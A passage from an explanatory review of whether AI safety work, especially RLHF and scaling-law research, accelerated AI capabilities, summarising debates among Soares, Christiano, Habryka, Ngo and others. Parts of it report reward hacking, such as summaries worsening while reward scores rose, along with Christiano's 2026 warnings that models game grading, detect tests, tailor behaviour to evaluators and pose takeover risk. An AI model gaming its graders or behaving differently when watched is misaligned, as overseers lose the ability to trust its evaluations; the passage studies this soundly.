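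Soares thinks the serial part of alignment research consists of finding the right concepts. He doubts that a larger team could have produced general relativity much faster, because somebody had to spend years rethinking the subject. He thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and the next generation learns enough from them to replace them. By contrast, thousands of people can observe how models behave at the same time. He believes that most researchers who defend speeding up AI as a side effect of their work are using up scarce serial time to get more parallel work done.

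The example depends on AGI being 26 years away. If it were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the serial work would not finish in time anyway. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long the serial work will take, so a more realistic version treats lost time as a lower chance of success. Suppose AGI arrives in 25 years and the serial work is equally likely to need any length of time up to 25 years. Each lost month then lowers the chance of finishing in time by 1/300. A safety field that sped up AI by 1% would bring AGI forward by three months and lower that chance by one percentage point. The field's parallel work would have to raise the chance of success by more than that to make up for the loss, and in Soares's model much of this work could wait until the last few years, when many more people would probably want to help.

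Christiano disagrees that alignment is serial while capabilities research is parallel, and says Soares offers no real evidence for the claim. Soares's readers also suggested that interpretability may itself be partly serial, because researchers had to work out how to interpret transformers at all before many people could join in. They noted that engineering work can usually be divided among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests, although one reply was that alignment is still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader asked whether AGI needs serial work too. If it does, safety research that adds only to the parallel part of capabilities work barely brings AGI closer. If AGI mostly needs bigger versions of existing models, few serial steps remain to slow it down.

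### Whether others would have done it anyway

Soares grants that mainstream research is less likely than unusual research to make a large counterfactual difference, because someone else is more likely to have the same idea a few months or years later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends his work on RLHF and argues that the more useful a technique becomes, the more certain it is that others would have developed it.

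Conjecture's researchers answered that obvious ideas can go unused for a long time, because few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning and, before ChatGPT, the market put little pressure on them to find every improvement. The researchers also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small speed-up this way, the speed-ups would add up. But Christiano's estimate of less than 1% already includes the whole safety field, so their warning matters only if his B is too low.

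One reader told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it achieved nothing for safety either. He replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most science and engineering has only this kind of effect. But speeding up AI also means doing things sooner, so by the same reasoning it matters too. Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, noted that if an advance is inevitable, this at most shows that the harm from speeding it up is small, and doesn't give anyone a reason to do capabilities work.

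Conjecture's researchers also argued that small advances compound, so a slight push early on could bring catastrophe much closer, because AI progress looks exponential for a time. Shah pointed out that their graph exaggerated this, because its "small" push cut the remaining time before catastrophe by a third to a half. Under exponential growth, a head start stays the same length. Suppose AI's abilities double every year and one discovery immediately raises them by 10%. The field would otherwise have needed about 50 days to make the same gain, so it reaches every later level about 50 days early, whether the discovery comes now or in ten years. The same holds for any growth whose pace depends only on the level already reached.

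Conjecture's researchers replied that the graph was only an illustration, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment. At 20% annual growth, that becomes more than $12 billion in ten years. Shah asked why a later discovery would attract only the same $2 billion. The simple calculation still has a real gap, as the example shows, because a discovery that attracts investors changes the pace of progress as well as its level.

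### Whether holding back creates an overhang

An overhang is unused potential that builds up while progress is held back and may later be released quickly. Christiano argues that if researchers avoid a useful technique, people will underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change when somebody uses it. On this view, speeding up progress now makes later progress somewhat slower.

In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI forward by only half a year, because investment, computing power and the training of new researchers take time to catch up. The world would lose a year now and regain half a year later. He expects safety research to be more useful close to the danger, so a later year may be worth two of today's, in which case the gain would offset the loss.

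A contributor from AI Impacts was cautious about Christiano's expectation that slower progress after an advance would make up for some of the time lost. In the group's preliminary work, which used limited data on past advances in AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to slow later progress. If the pattern holds for AI, less of the lost time would be made up than Christiano expects.

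Conjecture's researchers see no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. They say that for a few years the technique was little known outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, and that its obscurity slowed AI progress considerably. Once it became public, companies began training models to reason this way. Christiano doubted this account. He thought the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive.

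Conjecture's researchers also objected that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, and if people already know about it, developers will build it into that next model from the start. For this reason, and because money and prestige already push researchers toward capabilities work, they wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. Shah said those incentives did not match his experience at the two places where he had worked on alignment. He thought that for many alignment researchers, social pressure and their own discomfort favoured safety work.

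Another participant proposed two conditions for closing an overhang early. People must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early must have no lasting effect on capabilities. It could have such an effect by attracting investment or giving researchers more time to build on the result. The second condition is hard to meet because impressive new abilities attract investors. Christiano himself thought faster progress had probably stopped being good for the world around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture's researchers put the turning point at GPT-2.

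## How reinforcement learning from human feedback affected the pace of AI

Critics who say that safety research speeds up AI most often point to RLHF. Safety researchers at OpenAI turned it into a practical way to train language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 set off a worldwide rush to invest in similar systems. How much of that rush RLHF caused depends on what the technique adds to a model and how soon others would have used it.

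### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. They first had people write good answers to a range of requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This preliminary stage, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning. RLHF starts from the resulting model and has three steps.

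In the first step, the model writes several answers to one request, and a paid rater ranks them. Ranking saves time because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The developers then train a reward model, a separate network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

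loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains it in two sentences, answer B digresses into the history of optics, and the rater prefers A. A half-trained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The gap of −1 gives A a 27% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

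In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and may give absurd scores to unusual ones. The developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point:

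reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

The two probabilities are how likely the model in training and the starting model are to give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, β might be 0.1. A sensible answer scores 2.0, and the model in training is 20 times as likely to give it as the starting model, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net score is 1.7. A string of flattering phrases scores 2.5, but the starting model would almost never write it. The model in training is 100,000 times as likely to, so the penalty is 1.15 and the net score is 1.35. Training therefore favours the sensible answer.

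### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour to give. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked the project to worries about AI whose objectives differ from people's values.

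Even in this first project, training on 1,400 simulated judgements produced slightly better results on the robot tasks than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave the robots more credit for promising behaviour along the way. Christiano and colleagues listed many earlier papers on learning from ratings and rankings, and presented their contribution as making the approach work for much harder tasks with modern neural networks.

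Language models took longer. A 2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, and the following year Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, began to build a larger team. The team's first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which covered tasks such as summarizing text and continuing a story in a given style. The summaries were disappointing because the models mostly copied passages from the original text, which the raters liked more than the researchers did.

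Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with the raters and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage.

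The same team also tested what happens when training optimises too heavily for the reward model's score. Raters liked the summaries better after light training, but with heavier training their opinion fell while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to roughly 13,000 requests and ranked answers to 33,000. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the full-sized InstructGPT did better still.

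| Alternative to the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |

### Why the result counts as both alignment and usefulness

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. By that standard, a model that does what the user asked is better aligned than one that rambles, and customers will also pay more for it. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text.

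InstructGPT did less well at avoiding harm. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, about as much when the prompt asked for neither respect nor toxicity, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. The team had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. Most of the gain in alignment was therefore in following instructions, the part with the clearest commercial value.

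In a narrower sense, the small model had not become more capable. It had learned no more than GPT-3, but it was much better at applying what it had learned to a given task. RLHF initially lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

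The distinction matters less for a company, because it sells what the model does for users. The final training runs for the large InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models for their customers' requests. An online commentary from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" because of the hundredfold difference in model size.

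### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods and a new set of conversations. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

Habryka gave RLHF most of the credit because he saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling language models. He recalled Christiano doubting that the effect could be so large, on the grounds that if it were, companies interested in capabilities would already be working on RLHF.

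To defend his figure of $10 billion in extra investment, Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought such totals might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. That half came to $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of it. He considered this reasonable for the most successful AI product to date. Another participant thought the $200–500 billion estimate was far too high and put the big companies' investment at around $50 billion.

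Christiano first objected that Habryka's method would give too many events too much credit. GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and better chips had all mattered too, and their supposed effects would add up to more than the variation they were meant to explain. He later acknowledged that independent effects don't simply add up, because some raise the total and others lower it. A hundred independent events worth $10 billion each would typically move the total by only $100 billion. With AI investment defined so broadly, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure.

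The two still disagreed about how much the money had sped up AGI. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected this money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and he feared that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Both estimates are guesses, and neither man had a tested way to calculate how many weeks a given investment would save.

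Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to ordinary users, making it easy for them to try, and releasing it when most people did not know how good language models had become. He argued that people would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also pointed to large improvements in the models between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which Habryka had left out of his comparison.

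Interviews with ChatGPT's developers in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) support both accounts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests didn't differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and better at inferring what users wanted. Liam Fedus said that the conversational data had made a big difference. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that the model was better aligned with what people wanted from it, but admitted that nobody at OpenAI understood why it had spread so fast.

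The earlier models are evidence for Christiano's view that format and access mattered. OpenAI had offered developers models tuned on human feedback since January 2022, and these had caused far less excitement than ChatGPT. But the first of its general text models to use the full RLHF procedure, text-davinci-003, came out only days before ChatGPT, so the public had little chance to react to RLHF without the chat interface.

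### Whether supervised training would have done nearly as well

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. The best measurement of the difference comes from the InstructGPT experiment, in which raters preferred the model trained with human feedback to the supervised model 73% of the time. By the sigmoid formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, the same as between the two answers about the sky. The advantage is clear, but raters still chose the supervised model's answer more than a quarter of the time.

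The experiment probably overstates what reinforcement learning itself contributed, because the RLHF model also benefited from the rankings. A company without RLHF could have spent the money for those rankings on more written answers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their summarisation experiment, where they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations. Neither experiment shows how good a model a company could have built by spending its whole budget on supervised training.

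Christiano also mentioned comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement from text-davinci-002 to its successor, text-davinci-003. One user who had tested the older model in conversation disagreed and found ChatGPT much better. Comparing the two davinci models isolates, at most, the effect of the reinforcement learning step, because OpenAI had already used human feedback to train text-davinci-002, which learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Other training data may also have changed between the two versions.

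Average answer quality may be the wrong measure of RLHF's effect. Another participant suggested that RLHF helps only modestly with producing good answers and more with preventing bad ones, and that the bad ones determine whether a large company is willing to release a product. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which alarmed users with aggressive replies in early 2023, though he relied on an outside observer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which was trained with RLHF, did not.

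The InstructGPT results don't settle this either. The supervised model was the least toxic model that Ouyang and colleagues tested, although they suspected it might be giving very short or broken answers. Overall, the evidence shows that RLHF made models noticeably better to use, but it doesn't support Habryka's stronger claim that RLHF accounts for most of ChatGPT's success, or Christiano's claim that supervised training works nearly as well.

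### How soon others would have built it

Habryka argued that other companies had plenty of time to copy RLHF before ChatGPT but did not. He did not count the one exception, Anthropic, because many of its staff had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. DeepMind, which presented an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, was not an independent case either, because its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had since moved there from OpenAI.

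Christiano replied that nobody with commercial motives had built RLHF earlier because it did not yet matter commercially. He expected that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have produced RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would speed up AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

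The research record supports Christiano's view that the idea would have appeared anyway. Stiennon and colleagues cited another group that in 2019 had trained a summarisation model on a reward learned from human ratings. They took their drift penalty from other researchers' work on dialogue, and their method for learning from comparisons came from research on ranking search results. People outside OpenAI therefore had all the main parts. OpenAI's team contributed larger models, better-trained raters and the persistence to turn a research method into a product.

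Christiano thought that if companies had never adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well. In that case, RLHF could not have sped up AI by much. If RLHF was much better, others would have built it for its value. This reasoning works only if companies can see that value in advance, and OpenAI itself did not foresee ChatGPT's success. Its rivals might have needed another year or more to discover what a well-trained chatbot was worth. RLHF could have sped up AI mainly by removing this delay, but the length of the delay is unknown.

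### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress during those years, which fits his estimate of a few days' acceleration (0.2–0.4% of four years is three to six days). He called these numbers wild guesses, and they include his language model work as well as RLHF.

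He did not consider the effect negligible, but he thought the lost time mattered little, because people were doing little to reduce AI risk in an average week of 2018. Bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week therefore meant losing little preparation. But an earlier AGI also leaves less time for anything that needs calendar time, such as legislation or the serial research that concerns Soares.

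Christiano also rejected holding back RLHF as a way to slow AI. He argued that RLHF mainly makes AI more useful and does little for the abilities that make it dangerous. He compared holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it would be a poor way to reduce the harm they do. He added that a delay would leave an overhang. The comparison is weaker if revenue from useful AI funds dangerous AI.

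Some critics thought RLHF was more dangerous than training a model only to imitate text, because a model that pursues reward may find harmful ways to get it. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he was unsure. He expected that if RLHF did have special risks, people would avoid them by studying it, and he thought it was unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of using it.

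He found the objection about timing most convincing. He had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. Safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. If so, they missed much of the benefit of starting early, but any speed-up still occurred.

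### Reasoning models and agents

Since 2024, AI companies have used far more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, which requires neither human raters nor a model of their preferences.

Reinforcement learning on automatic rewards is older than RLHF. Christiano and colleagues noted that it already worked well wherever someone could specify the reward, as in many games. Before OpenAI's RLHF projects, researchers had also used it to raise the scores of summaries and translations on standard automatic metrics. The idea behind reasoning models, training on automatic rewards, therefore doesn't depend on RLHF.

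Reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning from automatic checks share practical methods. In both, developers start from a pretrained language model, have it write many answers, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's safety researchers had to build substantial infrastructure to do this with large models, and their experience would have been useful to anyone who later replaced human feedback with another source of reward. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used both methods. Its developers used automatic checks for mathematics and code, partly because they feared that the model would learn to exploit a learned reward model. They later added learned models of human preferences to make it more helpful and harmless.

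Many tasks that companies want agents to do, such as writing a report, can't be checked automatically, so developers often use another AI model to grade them, much as a reward model would. RLHF probably made this training easier to develop, but companies with so much to gain from reasoning models would have built the necessary tools anyway. Christiano's estimate of a few days predates reasoning models, so he could not account for how well they would work.

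In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Part of his concern, Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He added that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they predict the evaluator wants, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The 2020 summarisation experiment had shown a mild form of the first problem, when the reward model's scores rose as the summaries got worse.

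Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10% in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He thought that better graders and fixes for this kind of cheating would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach was more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. He wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now."

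As with InstructGPT, the alignment gains from better graders are hard to separate from the capability gains. Training an agent with a grader that detects faked test results makes the agent more honest and also better at writing code that works.

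## Safety researchers' part in building large language models and the companies behind them

Companies can copy RLHF from a paper, but papers leave out much of what it takes to build a large language model. Engineers learn how to keep a huge training run stable, which experiments failed and how far a rival has got, and they take this knowledge with them when they change employers. A new company can also speed up AI development without discovering anything, because it gives rivals a reason to hurry and investors another company to fund.

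Christiano's main example of safety-minded people speeding up AI on purpose is GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who led its training, had also started OpenAI's safety team.

### What the scaling laws measured

The team's work on scaling began with measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and position, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They then measured each model's loss on new text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next. If the model gave the right token a 50% chance, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a 10% chance, 2.30.

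The loss fell smoothly as a power of model size (N), data (D) and computing power (C):

loss = (N₀/N)^0.076

loss = (D₀/D)^0.095

loss = (C₀/C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants the researchers fitted to their results. Each equation holds when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the data cuts it by 6%, and doubling the computing power cuts it by 3%. The returns diminish quickly. Halving the loss through computing power alone would take about a million (2^20) times as much. But the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. A company could therefore train some cheap models, extend the curve, and estimate how well an expensive model would do before paying for it.

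Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times as large, use only about twice as much data, and stop training well before the model has learned all it can. They estimated that this would reach the same loss with 65% less computing than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to that point. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect, so a company that wanted a better model had little reason to wait for a cleverer design. Hoffmann and colleagues refined these recommendations in 2022, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

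GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which the curve had not predicted. Anthropic researchers later described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). That combination makes scaling laws more useful to an investor, who needs to know that the next model will be better, than to a safety researcher, who needs to know whether it will be able to do something dangerous.

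### Why a safety team worked on scaling

Kaplan and colleagues don't mention safety in their abstract or discussion. They thank Christiano and Olah, among others, for comments, and credit Amodei with guidance throughout. The evidence for a safety motive comes from later statements. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Olah said that the safety team had done the scaling work partly because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and safety seriously. Amodei agreed, and added that the "whole reason" for scaling up the models was that the earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

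Richard Ngo's essay on safety researchers' part in the AI race, *What just happened?* (2026), quotes similar statements from two reported histories of the period. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Mallaby lists Christiano as another supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

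Amodei's phrase "whole reason" is probably too strong. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. GPT-3 was also commercially attractive, even without RLHF. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman called GPT-3 OpenAI's first general-purpose system with immediate commercial uses. The safety team may have wanted a larger model for its experiments, but the company had other reasons to pay for one.

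Ngo cited the scaling-laws paper as evidence that Amodei would publish even a result that directly sped up AI. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the criticism but still thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

### Safety concerns in the founding of three companies

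The idea of building AGI to make it safe is older than OpenAI. As Ngo understands it, MIRI once planned to build AGI itself because it thought AGI made with existing methods probably could not be aligned.

Shane Legg had given talks warning about the risk from AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. By the time Ngo joined in 2018, another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, held almost all the executive power. Legg had recently started two teams. One worked on AGI safety, and the other secretively tried to train more general agents in simulated worlds. Some of Ngo's friends at the company nicknamed the second the "danger team". Both teams struggled to hire because they took AGI more seriously than most of their colleagues did.

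Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Hao writes that OpenAI repeatedly justified its behaviour by assuming that AGI was inevitable, so it had to build ever more powerful models to prepare itself and society. Competition for staff also shaped its early plans. In emails from early 2016 that OpenAI later published, its founders discussed how to recruit the best people in the world. One set a target of a significant result within six to nine months, to attract the notice of "key talent around the world". By the end of 2020, OpenAI had added a profit-making arm and a partnership with Microsoft to fund its mission.

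Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, largely because they believed that safety research needs frontier models. By early 2022, at least four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper worked there. Anthropic's first paper described training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its researchers wrote that general-purpose AI had previously been too weak to study, but that large language models now made it possible to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd, because no such assistant existed whose behaviour needed fixing. Anthropic had to create one, and it was the predecessor of the company's main product.

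Irving's move to DeepMind shows how much one person can bring from one company to another. Hassabis doubted that a system trained only on text could understand the world, but Irving argued that text already contains the knowledge of people who live in the world. According to Mallaby, Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he could urge them to catch up. In 2020, he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, the RLHF chatbot. Hassabis later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

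### Ngo's case against "pragmatic alignment"

Ngo worked at DeepMind until 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he knew many of the people he criticises. He argues that safety researchers played a major part in advancing AI at all three companies, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. He complains that people who set out to advance safety ahead of capabilities often did the opposite, which he calls "pessimization", and that their colleagues failed to hold them to account. He is not confident, however, that faster AI has been bad for the world.

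Ngo's explanation starts with the standard of differential progress. To apply it, a researcher must imagine what would have happened without the work, and so many stories are possible that people who want to work on something exciting or prestigious can usually find one that supports it. Ngo thinks a healthy community would have challenged these stories, but alignment researchers were too afraid to publicly criticise powerful people. He includes himself, recalling that he once downvoted a critical post because he feared alienating OpenAI.

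In a reply to a reader, Ngo sketched how the meaning of "alignment research" broadened. MIRI worked directly on the hard parts of alignment, as did Christiano before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on RLHF in the hope that it would lead to better methods of supervision. Amodei scaled up language models in the hope that RLHF would work on them. Each step was further from the original problem, but people came to see each as a typical example of caring about alignment. According to Ngo, Christiano's good reputation then made OpenAI's overall strategy look sounder than it was.

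WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, is one of Ngo's main examples. John Schulman gave safety reasons for the project, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined it. WebGPT already had a question-and-answer format and RLHF training. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and Ngo believes ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

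Ngo also disputes the argument that using up an overhang slows later progress. That argument assumes that something else will hold AI back, but safety researchers have found reasons to speed up one input after another. Scarce hardware was the best candidate for a lasting limit, but AI's success then attracted so much capital that, by Ngo's figures, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One reader replied that if AI reaches a dangerous level earlier, less hardware will exist at that point, so AI should advance more slowly from there. The reader conceded that impressive models attract hardware investment, which could cancel the benefit.

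Ngo would drop "alignment research" as a rallying cry and instead promote careful scientific study of how AI works. He wants researchers to choose as if many others will copy their choice, and to state publicly which beliefs their plans depend on. Ngo says that if Amodei had openly promised that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, the company's staff could have reacted when it began advancing them. He compares safety researchers who expect to come out ahead to investors who recognise a bubble but plan to sell just before it bursts, which makes the bubble bigger even if they are right.

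### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), wrote one of the most detailed replies. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to change course if those choices had made things worse. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of safety research making AI more valuable, but thought Ngo had simply assumed the benefits were close to zero.

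Marks listed some of these benefits: today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they give some help with investigating AI behaviour, a task where success is hard to score automatically. Fortune (2024) also credited AI safety researchers working on AGI with some of the most effective ways to stop language models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Marks added that any real progress on alignment was bound to help sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck.

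Other readers questioned Ngo's standard of comparison. Many of the people he criticised had said that speeding up AI was bad but that other effects could outweigh it. To show that they failed by their own standards, he would have to estimate both the harm from speeding up AI and the size of the other effects. Ngo replied that nobody can do this reliably, which is why such arguments are so easy to abuse. Another participant thought it implausible that safety researchers had made alignment worse than if they had never existed, though they might have done worse than if they had taken an obvious alternative, such as staying out of capabilities work.

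Ngo's claims about motives are the weakest part of his case. One reader thought that honest disagreement about strategy explained more than self-deception did. A former researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling colleagues at the time that web browsing was not a good way to make AI safe. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 summarisation experiment because the team measured how the method broke down under heavy training. This surprised Ngo and moved him a little towards thinking that the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. His history of who built what is better supported, since much of it comes from the participants.

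### Where safety researchers work now

In early 2026, an AI safety researcher judged that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. He thought that in 2024 it had employed less than half, though still more than any other organisation. Both estimates are his impressions rather than counts. A reader objected that many safety organisations are separate from Anthropic.

An employer's name also doesn't show what its staff work on. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay suggested in passing that 90% of Anthropic's people work on capabilities, which fits Arb Research's low estimate of the size of safety teams. Even official safety jobs can add to capabilities indirectly. Marks noted that companies can assign people who aren't mainly motivated by safety to alignment work on products. A safety researcher who takes such a job may free a colleague to work on capabilities.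 Marks thinks that speeding up a favourite company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and that Anthropic already has so many safety-minded capabilities staff that one more would have little influence.

Safety researchers have more to gain by joining a company. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them think before answering. The group wrote nothing about these ideas and worked on other things. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit expects that the group's members would have become richer and better known if they had pursued the ideas. He thinks most people can't keep making such sacrifices, and that their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice also seems right.

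Some researchers have left AI companies anyway. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small organisation that studies alignment theory. Irving joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. He thought the arguments for safety work at AI companies were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Carl Shulman, who worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013, became research director of the investment fund Situational Awareness. Ngo says the fund has put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. A reader objected that the fund doesn't represent the safety field, because its founder openly favours a race to superintelligence.

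### Whether others would have scaled up anyway

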